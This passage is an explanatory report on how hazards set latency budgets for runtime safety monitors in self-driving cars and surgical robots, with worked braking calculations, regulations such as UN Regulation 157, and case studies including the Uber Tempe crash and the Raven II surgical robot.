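# Latency budgets for runtime safety monitors in driving and medical robotics, and whether distilled models can meet them

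## What a runtime monitor does and why its speed matters

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a machine while it works and raises an alarm or starts a safer behaviour, called a fallback, when its checks indicate that the situation has become unsafe. In a car, the fallback may be braking or pulling over, and in a surgical robot it may be holding the instrument still or handing control to the surgeon. Monitors exist because safety cannot always be proved in advance. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that methods for proving a system safe before use typically assume a complete and accurate model of it, which is rarely available for learned software on an open street. A monitor checks only the run in progress and does not prove that the system is safe in general.

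A runtime monitor has to raise its alarm while the fallback can still prevent harm, a constraint that checks made before the run don't face. The longest time the monitor may take is its latency budget. Large AI models recognise dangers that older detectors miss, but they take longer to respond, so engineers who want to build monitors from them often struggle to meet the budget.

### From sensor to fallback

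A sensor delivers measurements, the monitor turns the recent ones into a verdict, an alarm passes a bad verdict on, and the fallback acts. The time from the onset of the hazard to the alarm is the detection delay. It includes the time the monitor spends computing (the inference time), the wait for input, and often the wait for a second reading to confirm the first. The surgical error detector in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) takes about 36 milliseconds to process one window of input. But each window spans two seconds, and in the paper's tests a new one started only every 1.2 seconds. An error that begins just after one window closes can therefore wait more than a second before the detector starts processing a window that includes it.

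A semantic hazard is a danger that comes from what a scene means and can't be detected from distances and speeds alone. For example, when a school bus has stopped to load children, with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, an oncoming car's lane is clear, but children may be about to cross. The monitor has to recognise the bus and its signals in the car's camera images, and the fallback is to brake and stay stopped until the arm folds in. At 35 miles per hour, the car travels nearly 16 metres for every second of delay.

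The example comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. One morning in January 2026, a driverless car in Austin run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

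Waymo had already traced earlier cases to another cause. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus set off again because the software concluded that they were in the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the fix works, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had reported it complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In both the January case and the recalled fault, the software wrongly decided to end the fallback, and a faster monitor that made the same decision would also have failed. Slowness was not the cause, because the cars had braked or were braking, and a stationary car can usually wait for a better answer.

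In the surgical example, which is smaller and quicker, a robot is suturing when the needle starts to slip from its gripper. A camera near the instrument tip picks up the movement, the monitor detects that it does not match a normal grasp, and the robot holds still until someone secures the needle. A slip can lead to a dropped needle, which counted as an unrecoverable state and ended the trial in *STITCH* (2024), a study of autonomous suturing. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) lists unintentional needle drops among the common errors when the needle passes from one hand to the other.

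Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, staged such slips in simulation. Their detector, trained only on successful runs, caught all 20 from the wrist camera, on average 0.44 seconds after the slip began. They did not study recovery, so it is unclear whether a 0.44-second delay leaves enough time to recover the needle.

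### Controlling, monitoring and explaining

Control, one of three jobs that are easily confused here, means repeatedly choosing the next movement. *LSRE* (2025), a paper on detecting semantic risks from inside the car, reports that perception and planning in driving typically run 10 to 20 times a second. Each round therefore has 50 to 100 milliseconds.

Monitoring runs alongside that loop and can have a looser deadline. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose an observer that examines the road once or twice a second and hands over to a fail-safe system when it finds something wrong. They accept about 500 milliseconds per answer because, they argue, semantic hazards develop over seconds. That reasoning fits a bus that comes into view far down a straight road much better than a child stepping out from behind the bus.

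The third job, explaining, happens after the event. The NTSB published its preliminary account seven weeks after the Austin incident, with the probable cause still undetermined, and the speed of that work did not affect anyone's safety that morning. Software for this job can be very fast and still be useless as a monitor. Roodabeh and colleagues point to an earlier surgical error detector, Chain-of-Gesture, with an inference time of about 7 milliseconds. Parts of it use later frames to assess earlier ones, which works on a recording but not in a live operation, where the later frames do not exist yet.

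So only controlling and monitoring have deadlines, which can be hard or soft. Under a hard real-time requirement, every answer must arrive on time, and a single late one counts as a system failure. Under a soft requirement, a late answer loses some or all of its value, but the designers tolerate a certain number of them. Suppose a monitor must give ten answers a second, each within 100 milliseconds, and over 100 seconds three of its 1,000 answers are late. It meets a soft requirement that 99% of answers be on time, but under a hard requirement it has failed three times, however fast it is on average.

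For cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 provides a measure for such limits, the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots that run on large models, that a safety check itself adds delay, which can make a correct decision worthless when a situation unfolds within milliseconds.

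### Counting detections and false alarms

A monitor that responds on time can still miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. Three figures describe these errors, and the test by Huang and colleagues provides numbers for all three. It used 400 recorded runs of four surgical tasks, of which 320 failed and 80 succeeded.

- **Recall** is the share of real hazards that the monitor flags. From the wrist camera it flagged 306 of the 320 failures, or 95.6%.
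- **False-alarm rate** is the share of safe cases that it flags. Here that was 2 of the 80 successful runs, or 2.5%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct. The monitor raised 308 alarms by this count and 306 were right, which is over 99%.

The monitor's precision would be lower in use, because four out of five runs in the test were failures by design. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, the monitor would raise about 10 correct alarms and about 25 false ones, and its precision would drop below 30%. A surgical team that finds most alarms are false may well start to ignore them.

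The unit of a false-alarm rate matters as much. A rate of 2.5% means one interruption in 40 operations if it is measured per run, but one every four seconds if it is measured per frame at ten frames a second. Published figures use runs, time windows and single frames, so comparing them means little without knowing which unit each one uses.

### Why large models became candidates

Older runtime safety methods, which *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) briefly surveys, monitor physical quantities such as distance and velocity. One family defines a safe distance and brakes when the gap gets too small. Another, known as Simplex, runs a simple, verified controller beside a more capable unverified one and switches to the simple one when needed. These methods can miss a stopped school bus in the opposite lane, because it need not violate a distance or velocity limit. Other methods check individual components,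 for instance by flagging when the car's object detector has low confidence in a detection.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) showed in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* that component checks can miss problems caused by combinations of familiar things, which a person sorts out at once. They started from two incidents with Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying traffic lights that were out of use, and the car's driver assistance disengaged. In the other, a car braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The object detector was arguably right both times, since the traffic lights and the stop sign were there.

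They rebuilt such scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added stranger ones with, for example, an elephant or a boat in the next lane. An object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases twice a second, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time, checked each item and classified the scene as normal or anomalous. The language model caught 92% of 50 anomalies, compared with 30% for a method that measures the detector's uncertainty and 48% for one that measures how unusual the image looks.

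However, the language model raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations, compared with 7% and 21% for the two older methods. At two observations a second, that is a false alarm every two or three seconds, more often than passengers would tolerate. The object detector caused many of these false alarms. When given correct descriptions of the scene, the same language model caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. But it was poor at the older methods' own task of catching the object detector's mistakes. It flagged 9% of the scenes with such a mistake, while the uncertainty method flagged 80%.

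The language model in the test is long obsolete. The experiment showed that it could recognize anomalies, but did not establish how quickly. An anomaly counted as caught if the model flagged any observation while the object was in view, so an alarm on the last frame earned as much credit as one on the first.

Elhafsi and colleagues also saw that turning images into phrases lost information. The phrase "house on the sidewalk", for a house beside it, caused a false alarm. A vision-language model (VLM) removes that step because it takes images and text together and answers in text. An image encoder cuts each picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the written question as one sequence and produces its answer piece by piece.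 The VLM that Runwal and colleagues used, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, has about seven billion parameters, the numbers set during training. In their video tests, it received five frames from five seconds of driving. In their basic prompt, they ask for a single word, "Anomaly" or "Normal", because each further piece of the answer requires another pass through the language model.

A large model is not the better monitor for every hazard, even when speed is ignored. Huang and colleagues also tested a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the slipping needle, giving it written descriptions of the task and its failures but no training on the task. Using the fixed camera, it flagged 3 of the 20 slips and wrongly flagged 5 of 20 successful runs. Using the wrist camera, it flagged no slips. It received one frame per second, which may be too few to show a slip, and detecting a slip depends more on tracking motion than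 on interpreting the scene. People originally proposed large models for hazards like the bus.

Distillation keeps some of a large model's ability without its delay. Before the car goes on the road, the large model (the teacher) processes many recorded scenes, with no time limit, and developers train a much smaller model (the student) to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal features. Only the student has to run in the car. *LSRE* follows this general pattern, with a VLM supervising the training offline and a light model running on the vehicle. The student learns what counts as dangerous from the teacher, so it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Other methods can also move the heavy computation to before the trip. In the wider sense, an offline predictor is anything that leaves only a fast evaluation or a lookup for run time, and it doesn't need a large teacher.

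### The argument under test

Ferrando draws these threads together in a few lines. Monitors in driving and medical robotics work within strict real-time budgets, queries to a large language model may exceed them, and lightweight distilled models or offline predictors are therefore necessary. His is a vision paper with no latency measurements behind the claim, and he leaves open where the boundary of feasible deployment lies. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

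1. The hazard sets a deadline, after which the fallback no longer prevents the harm.
2. A large model queried at that moment answers too late.
3. A small model, or a predictor prepared in advance, answers in time.
4. That smaller predictor still detects enough of the hazards, with few enough false alarms, to do the monitor's job.

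## How a hazard sets the deadline, and the deadlines in driving

The first of the four premises is that a hazard sets a deadline. Car engineers have to work out such deadlines whenever they design electronic brakes or steering, but they do it for faults, and most of what a large model would watch for on the road is not a fault. The same method works for these other hazards with some changes, and it gives very different deadlines for different hazards.

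### The fault-tolerant time interval

The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) comes from ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Suppose the electronics of a steering motor fail and the motor starts to pull the car to the left. The FTTI runs from the failure to the earliest moment the car could be somewhere dangerous if nothing on board intervenes.

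Two shorter times have to fit inside it. The fault detection time runs from the fault to the moment a safety mechanism notices it, and the fault reaction time runs from there until the car is in a safe state, for instance with the motor's power cut. Together they make up the fault handling time:

fault detection time + fault reaction time = fault handling time ≤ FTTI

A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments (2023) applies this to a family of microcontrollers. Some of the chip's self-checks run all the time, while the application software starts others periodically. The detection time for each check is the longest it could take to find a fault, so a periodic check has to run often enough to fit the interval. If a check runs every 50 milliseconds and takes 5 milliseconds, a fault that arises just after the check has passed can go unnoticed for about 55 milliseconds. If cutting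 the power takes another 20, the total is about 75, which fits an FTTI of 100 milliseconds. With a check every 100 milliseconds, the total would be about 125, which is too long, even though the average fault would still be caught in time.

Deriving the 100 milliseconds is harder. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, note that the standard calls for engineers to identify the interval and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. They propose a process that covers the whole of development and turns timing constraints into requirements for the parts. The start of the interval is easy to identify because engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs. The interval ends when the hazardous event begins, and current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when that is, according to Jones, Gangadhar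 and colleagues (2024) in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*.

Two papers try to determine that moment. In *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) set a limit on how far a truck may travel because of the malfunction before the risk becomes unreasonable. They then simulate the hazard in a vehicle experiment and convert the distance into a time. In an invented example, if engineers accept 5 extra metres of stopping distance at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), the brakes may respond 5 / 22.2 = 0.23 seconds late. The 2024 paper replaces the distance with a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as proximity, relative speed and visibility. Engineers choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction and traffic situation, inject the fault, and measure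 how long the score takes to cross the threshold. The shortest time they find for a hazard is its FTTI.

Both methods still depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose the 5 metres or the score. But people can argue about a distance more easily than about a number of milliseconds, and once they agree on the distance, they can calculate the time from it.

### From faults to hazards on the road

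When a child steps into the road, nothing in the car has failed, so there is no FTTI in the standard's sense. The same reasoning still works if the clock starts with the hazard instead of a fault and stops at the harm. A monitor and its fallback prevent the harm if

wait for the next input + sensing + inference + confirmation + actuation and manoeuvre ≤ time to harm

The first four terms add up to the detection delay. Their latency budget is the time to harm minus the time the fallback takes.

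At ten frames a second, the wait for the next camera frame is at most 0.1 seconds. The observer that Runwal and colleagues propose checks the road only once or twice a second, so the wait can reach 0.5 or even 1 second before any computing starts. Sensing covers exposing the image and transferring it to the computer. It also requires a line of sight, so if the child runs out from behind a van, no monitor can detect the part of the run that the van hides.

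The inequality should use a slow inference time rather than the average, because the hazard may well coincide with a slow inference.

Waiting for confirmation before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but adds delay. Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 2.5% of safe ones. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut false alarms from one every four seconds to about one every two hours, and would add 0.2 seconds of delay. The real gain is smaller because the errors are not independent. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard, for example, can trigger a false flag in every frame while it stays in view. Confirmation also lowers recall. A monitor that flags a real hazard in 90% of frames would, on the same assumption, flag three given frames in a row only 73% of the time. At two frames a second, the same rule adds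 a full second of delay, so slow monitors have the least time for confirmation.

The last term on the left is the fallback itself. Brakes take time to build up pressure, and then the car has to stop.

### Braking for an obstacle at 50 and 100 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a pallet 40 metres ahead in its lane will reach the pallet in 40 / 13.9 = 2.88 seconds if it does not brake. If it brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm but well short of what good tyres can do on a dry road, it needs v²/2a = 19.3 metres to stop, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. It must therefore start braking within the first 20.7 metres, which it covers in 1.49 seconds.

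The stop itself lasts 2.8 seconds, and it is tempting to subtract that from 2.88 and conclude that the monitor has no time at all. But the car covers less and less ground as it slows, so the right amount to subtract is half the stopping time, or v/2a = 1.39 seconds. For an obstacle at distance d, in general:

time left before braking must begin = d/v − v/2a

Doubling the speed halves the first term and doubles the second. At 100 km/h, the car cannot stop before reaching the pallet 40 metres ahead, even if it brakes immediately.

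| Speed | Distance to obstacle | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 19.3 m | 1.49 s |
| 100 km/h | 40 m | 77.2 m | none |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77.2 m | 0.46 s |
| 100 km/h | 119 m | 77.2 m | 1.5 s |

The last row gives the distance at which the faster car would have as much time as the slower one. At 100 km/h, each extra second of processing requires another 28 metres of clear view.

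The 90 metres come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without further input from the driver. It requires the sensors to be able to detect a target at least 46 metres ahead for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h, assuming braking at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance leaves 1.1 seconds at 60 km/h and about half a second at each of the listed speeds from 80 km/h upwards. A slow model can't use that half second to finish recognising a target, because the regulation defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target *and* generate a control signal.

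Part of the half second is lost while the braking force builds up. In the regulation's model of a human driver, braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². At that rate, a car needs about 0.4 seconds to reach 5 m/s². Because the car is already slowing a little during this time, it loses only about half that time, 0.2 seconds. That leaves the monitor roughly 1.3 seconds for the pallet at 50 km/h, and a quarter of a second for an obstacle 90 metres ahead at 100 km/h.

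The observer in Runwal and colleagues' paper takes about 0.5 seconds per answer. If it checks the scene twice a second, the wait for the next check and the answer together take up to 1 second. That is within the 1.3 seconds available at 50 km/h and leaves a little time for the camera, but not enough for a second check. If it checks once a second, the total can reach 1.5 seconds, which is too late. At 100 km/h and 90 metres, it is too late at either rate because the answer alone takes twice the time available.

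A late alarm can still reduce the harm. If braking for the pallet starts half a second after the last safe moment, the car hits it at about 30 km/h instead of 50, with little more than a third of the energy. The budget is a sharp limit only for avoiding the collision. That difference in speed matters a great deal when the obstacle is a person, which is a reason to let a late alarm trigger the brakes.

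### Steering faults, sudden obstacles and slow scenes

Deadlines differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the hazard and the fallback, so driving has no single latency budget.

Faults in steering and brakes leave the least time. The method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2021 covers only motion along the length of the truck, but the same arithmetic works for sideways motion. United Nations Regulation 157 takes 0.375 metres as the distance that a car normally wanders from the middle of its lane. If a steering fault accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s² (an assumed value), the car drifts that far in half a second, so detection and reaction must both fit into that time to keep it within its normal wander. A stronger sideways acceleration leaves less time. Detecting these faults doesn't require a language model, because they show up in currents, torques and memory checks that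 a microcontroller can test many times a second.

Sudden obstacles leave around a second. On motorways the typical case is a car that cuts in. Regulation 157 requires the automated car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle cutting in if, at the moment its front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision is greater than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The first part is the braking term from the pallet example, with a deceleration of 6 m/s². For a difference of 10 metres per second it comes to 0.83 seconds, so the car must cope with any cut-in that leaves it more than 1.18 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds are all that the formula grants for everything else, and a brake build-up like the one in the driver model would use most of them. What makes the rule workable is a further condition: it applies only if the other vehicle's sideways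 movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. From the first visible movement, then, the system has a little over a second in the tightest case.

The regulation's "competent and careful" human driver is no faster, taking 0.4 seconds to judge the risk once the other car has left its normal path and another 0.75 seconds until the brakes start to act. The car therefore starts slowing after 1.15 seconds and reaches full braking after 1.75 seconds. The regulation uses these figures to sort crashes into preventable and unpreventable ones, but notes that an automated system may prevent some that the model driver would not. A second model in the same annex describes a driver who anticipates the cut-in and starts braking gently before it becomes an emergency. Anticipating the cut-in helps more than reacting quickly, because the driver's reaction begins earlier.

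A car braking hard in front sets a deadline in a similar way. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds to the vehicle ahead. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower can start braking up to 1.6 seconds after the leader without hitting it, so the total latency budget equals the gap.

Semantic hazards usually leave several seconds. Suppose the stopped school bus comes into view 100 metres ahead of a car doing 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second). Regulation 157's target for a controlled stop with no driver response is at most 4 m/s², and at that rate about 4.4 seconds remain before braking has to begin. Even an observer that runs once a second and double-checks its answer would meet that deadline. If a child then steps out from behind the bus when the car is 15 metres away and still at full speed, no monitor can react fast enough to prevent the collision,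 because stopping takes 17.5 metres even with immediate braking at 7 m/s². The slow observer could have helped by recognising the bus several seconds earlier, so that the car had already stopped when the child appeared. This is the strongest argument for putting a large model in a car. Around a bend, though, the same bus may come into view at only 40 metres, which leaves about 0.6 seconds before braking has to begin.

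The deadline is much earlier when the system hands control back to a person. Under Regulation 157, a system that asks the driver to take over and gets no response normally waits at least 10 seconds after the request before starting a controlled stop. At 100 km/h the car travels 278 metres in that time and needs another 96 to stop at 4 m/s². A monitor that relied on this sequence alone would have to recognise the hazard about 370 metres away, roughly four times the detection range that the regulation requires at that speed. That may be feasible for worsening weather or a mapped motorway exit, but not for a load that has fallen off a truck. In that case the car has to brake by itself, and the regulation requires it to remain able to do so while it waits for the driver.

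### What the rules require of a monitor

Regulation 157 sets no explicit deadline for a monitor that watches the road. It requires outcomes, such as avoiding a collision, and leaves the manufacturer to divide up the time. If the system fails, the regulation requires an immediate request to the driver "upon detection", but it does not limit how long detection may take. It also allows the system to operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, where a school bus should not be loading children.

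The regulation sets separate time limits for one monitor, which watches the driver. If the driver is out of the seat for more than one second, the system must ask the driver to take over. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of activity, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It must then warn the driver immediately and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, ask the driver to take over. These limits are generous compared with what an obstacle on the road allows, but they show that a regulator can write a detection time into law when the thing to detect is simple enough to define.

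Newer and broader rules rely less on fixed figures. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's and an audited system for managing safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes its core as a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, in place of a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entry records a proposed clarification of the human benchmark. Under the proposal, the competent and careful driver is a general concept, manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and no one approach counts as better than another. On that reading,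 the 0.4 and 0.75 seconds in Regulation 157 would be one option among several.

The new rules come in two versions: a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. Engineers are still working out how to apply the regulation, and a first workshop on its practical use met in October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

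Rules for automatic emergency braking, which cover far more cars, are also based on results. The standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires a car to avoid contact with a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy in set tests, and the maker decides how to divide up the milliseconds.

No official deadline rules out putting a large model into a monitor. But a company that wants to do so has to derive the deadline itself, for each hazard and each fallback, and then defend it to an assessor.

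### One second of confirmation in Tempe

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the hard case for the confirmation term. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

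The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and as unknown again a second later. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her previous positions and treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

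The system placed her in the car's path and recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then paused for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this pause, which they called action suppression, for any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt onset of braking, because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that case, the design called for an audible warning and a gradual slowdown instead of full braking. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

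The one-second pause made less difference because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if it had started braking at once, within those limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour. Concern about false alarms led to both the pause and the weak braking, which together left almost no fallback. The system lost much more time, 4.4 seconds, between first detecting her and recognising the emergency.

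The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before a planned action may be reasonable in a system under development, where errors are to be expected. It objected to combining the pause with a refusal to brake when braking could make the crash less severe but not prevent it. It named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection.

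Those 3.5 seconds look like an inviting budget for a large model. A system that needed a whole second to conclude "a person is walking a bicycle across the road" would have done better than one that gave a string of quick wrong answers. But the 3.5 seconds belong to the radar and the laser scanner. In the recording from the driving system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, which is roughly when full braking had to begin. A vision-language model fed by that camera would have had almost no time left. (The investigators found that people at the scene could see considerably better at night than another of the car's cameras suggests.)

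The car already had a simpler monitor, Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had disabled it because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The British research centre Thatcham repeated the scene on a test track with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

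Uber later shortened the pause in steps and then removed it, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed full braking even when it could only reduce the damage. It also changed the system to keep an object's track when the label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake less than half a second later, early enough to stop. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking without the pause. By then, though, it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, where a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45, so the software has more time before it must start braking.

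## The deadlines in medical robotics

The inequality that sets a car's latency budget also applies to a surgical robot, but with very different numbers. At 50 km/h, a car needs nearly 20 metres to stop. A surgical arm can respond to a new command within a few hundredths of a second, but it may have only a millimetre to stop in, and stopping may be the wrong response if the arm is holding tissue. Some deadlines in medical robotics are shorter than any in driving, while others are seconds or even an hour long.

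### Control layers and their speeds

The lowest layer of control in a surgical robot drives the motors. On Raven II, an open research robot with two cable-driven arms, the software runs at 1,000 cycles a second, according to *Raven* (2019). In each one-millisecond cycle, it reads the motor positions and sends the next command.

A learned policy, which chooses movements from camera images, works more slowly. Huang and colleagues ran one on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform based on a commercial surgical robot. The policy chose a new action about 10 times a second, and software filled in the positions between actions so that the arm received 100 commands a second. At the highest layer, the surgeon or a planning program takes seconds to decide what to grasp or cut next.

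A monitor's latency budget depends on the layer it guards. A faulty motor command can do harm within milliseconds. A bad action from a policy usually takes a few tenths of a second to show, and a bad plan takes longer still. For example, if a surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct while removing a gallbladder, the monitor has the few seconds it takes the instrument to reach the duct and close. A large model can help most at this layer, where the hazards are semantic and it has the most time to run.

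Measured warning times vary widely even on one robot. In *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019) recorded volunteers moving blocks with the Raven II robot, as a stand-in for removing dead tissue. They used the recordings to learn the normal range of positions and gripper angles for each step, then replayed the movements with faults added. On average, the alarm came 1.7 seconds before the failure when the fault was a sudden jump, and 14.4 seconds before it when the robot dropped the block. Widening the normal range by one standard deviation cut the warning time for drops to 11.4 seconds and removed one of two false alarms, but the monitor then missed all ten jumps.

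Monitors may have much less time to react to human errors than to robot faults. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* reports an average reaction window of 1,693 milliseconds for faults on Raven II, but only 57 milliseconds for surgeons' errors in recorded suturing. The longer window came from artificial faults in a block-moving task, so it is weak evidence that a monitor would have seconds to react during an operation.

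The slowest hazard on Raven II is cable stretch, which develops over hours. As the cables stretch under load, the joint positions that the robot reports drift away from the true ones. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) reports a drift of 0.8 degrees in one joint over six hours with a 500-gram load, which it converts to about 6 millimetres at the instrument tip, or 1 millimetre an hour. A monitor that examines a fraction of a second at a time can't distinguish this drift from the noise of normal movement. The researchers therefore added a second check, which compares the readings with an external sensor about once an hour. Even a very slow model would have time for this check, although two fitted straight lines are enough.

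### Checking a command before the motors act

The tightest published deadline comes from research on sabotage. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed that malicious software on Raven II's control computer could alter motor commands after they had passed the robot's safety checks. The arm then jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. A monitor that relied on joint positions would detect the jump only after the instrument had moved.

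Their monitor therefore intercepts each command and predicts its effect before the motors receive it. It uses the arm's current state to solve the equations of motion for the next millisecond, and raises an alarm if the predicted movement is abnormally fast. The researchers wanted to catch any jump of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit they based on feedback from expert surgeons. Such a jump corresponds to a speed of at least half a metre per second, far faster than careful work near tissue.

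The normal control work and the safety check must both finish within the one-millisecond control cycle, because a late command can itself disturb the arm. To save time, the researchers modelled only the three joints that position the instrument and left out the four that mainly turn it. They also compared two ways of solving the equations. The simpler one took 0.011 milliseconds per step on average and the more elaborate one 0.032, with little difference in accuracy, so they chose the simpler one, which uses about 1% of the cycle.

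This monitor raises an alarm only when motor acceleration, motor velocity and joint velocity are all abnormal in the same prediction, so it does not have to wait for a second reading to confirm the first. A monitor with several independent signals can check whether they agree instead of doing some of the waiting that a camera-based monitor has to do.

A monitor can take longer than a millisecond to respond to some bad commands. In the simulations, small errors in the motor commands affected the robot's state only if they lasted more than 64 milliseconds, because the controller corrected shorter ones in later cycles. Larger errors could move the instrument sooner.

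A large model does not belong in this loop and would not help there, because cameras on these robots typically deliver images far less often than the motors receive commands. Yasar and colleagues recorded video at 30 frames a second, or one image every 33 milliseconds, so a 2-millisecond jump can begin and end between two images.

Even a fast, small neural network can detect such a jump too late. Zhang and colleagues tested one that takes 0.662 milliseconds per output on Raven II's own control computer, without a graphics processor. That is less than one control cycle, though it excludes the time to pass data to and from the network. But each output covers 227 milliseconds of recorded movement, while the arm completes 90% of a commanded jump in 9 to 26 milliseconds, depending on the joint, so the network can only assess the movement afterwards. For corruption that builds up gradually, the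 researchers estimate that a predictive version could give some tens of milliseconds of warning. It would give none for an abrupt jump, because the data look normal until the jump begins.

### From a safe margin to a deadline

For an instrument moving towards something it must not touch, the calculation is simpler than for a car:

time before contact = safe margin / tool speed

The monitor's budget is this time minus the time the arm needs to stop. Raven II's slowest positioning joint takes 26 milliseconds to carry out most of a commanded movement, and that figure can serve as a rough allowance for stopping.

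A margin of 1 millimetre is reasonable for soft-tissue surgery. Zhang and colleagues use it as the largest acceptable deviation, in line with published accuracy requirements for abdominal surgery, and Alemzadeh and colleagues set out to detect a jump of the same size.

Retinal surgery has much smaller margins. In one common procedure, the surgeon peels a membrane off the retina. *Haptic Shared Control Framework with Interaction Force Constraint* gives the membrane's average thickness as 60 micrometres. A tool that goes deeper than that reaches the retina, which does not regenerate.

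The speeds in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how strongly the result depends on them.

| Setting | Margin | Assumed tool speed | Time before contact | Left after 26 ms for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue, slow approach | 1 mm | 5 mm/s | 200 ms | 174 ms |
| Soft tissue, brisk movement | 1 mm | 20 mm/s | 50 ms | 24 ms |
| Soft tissue, fast movement | 1 mm | 50 mm/s | 20 ms | none |
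| Retina, slow approach | 0.06 mm | 0.5 mm/s | 120 ms | 94 ms |
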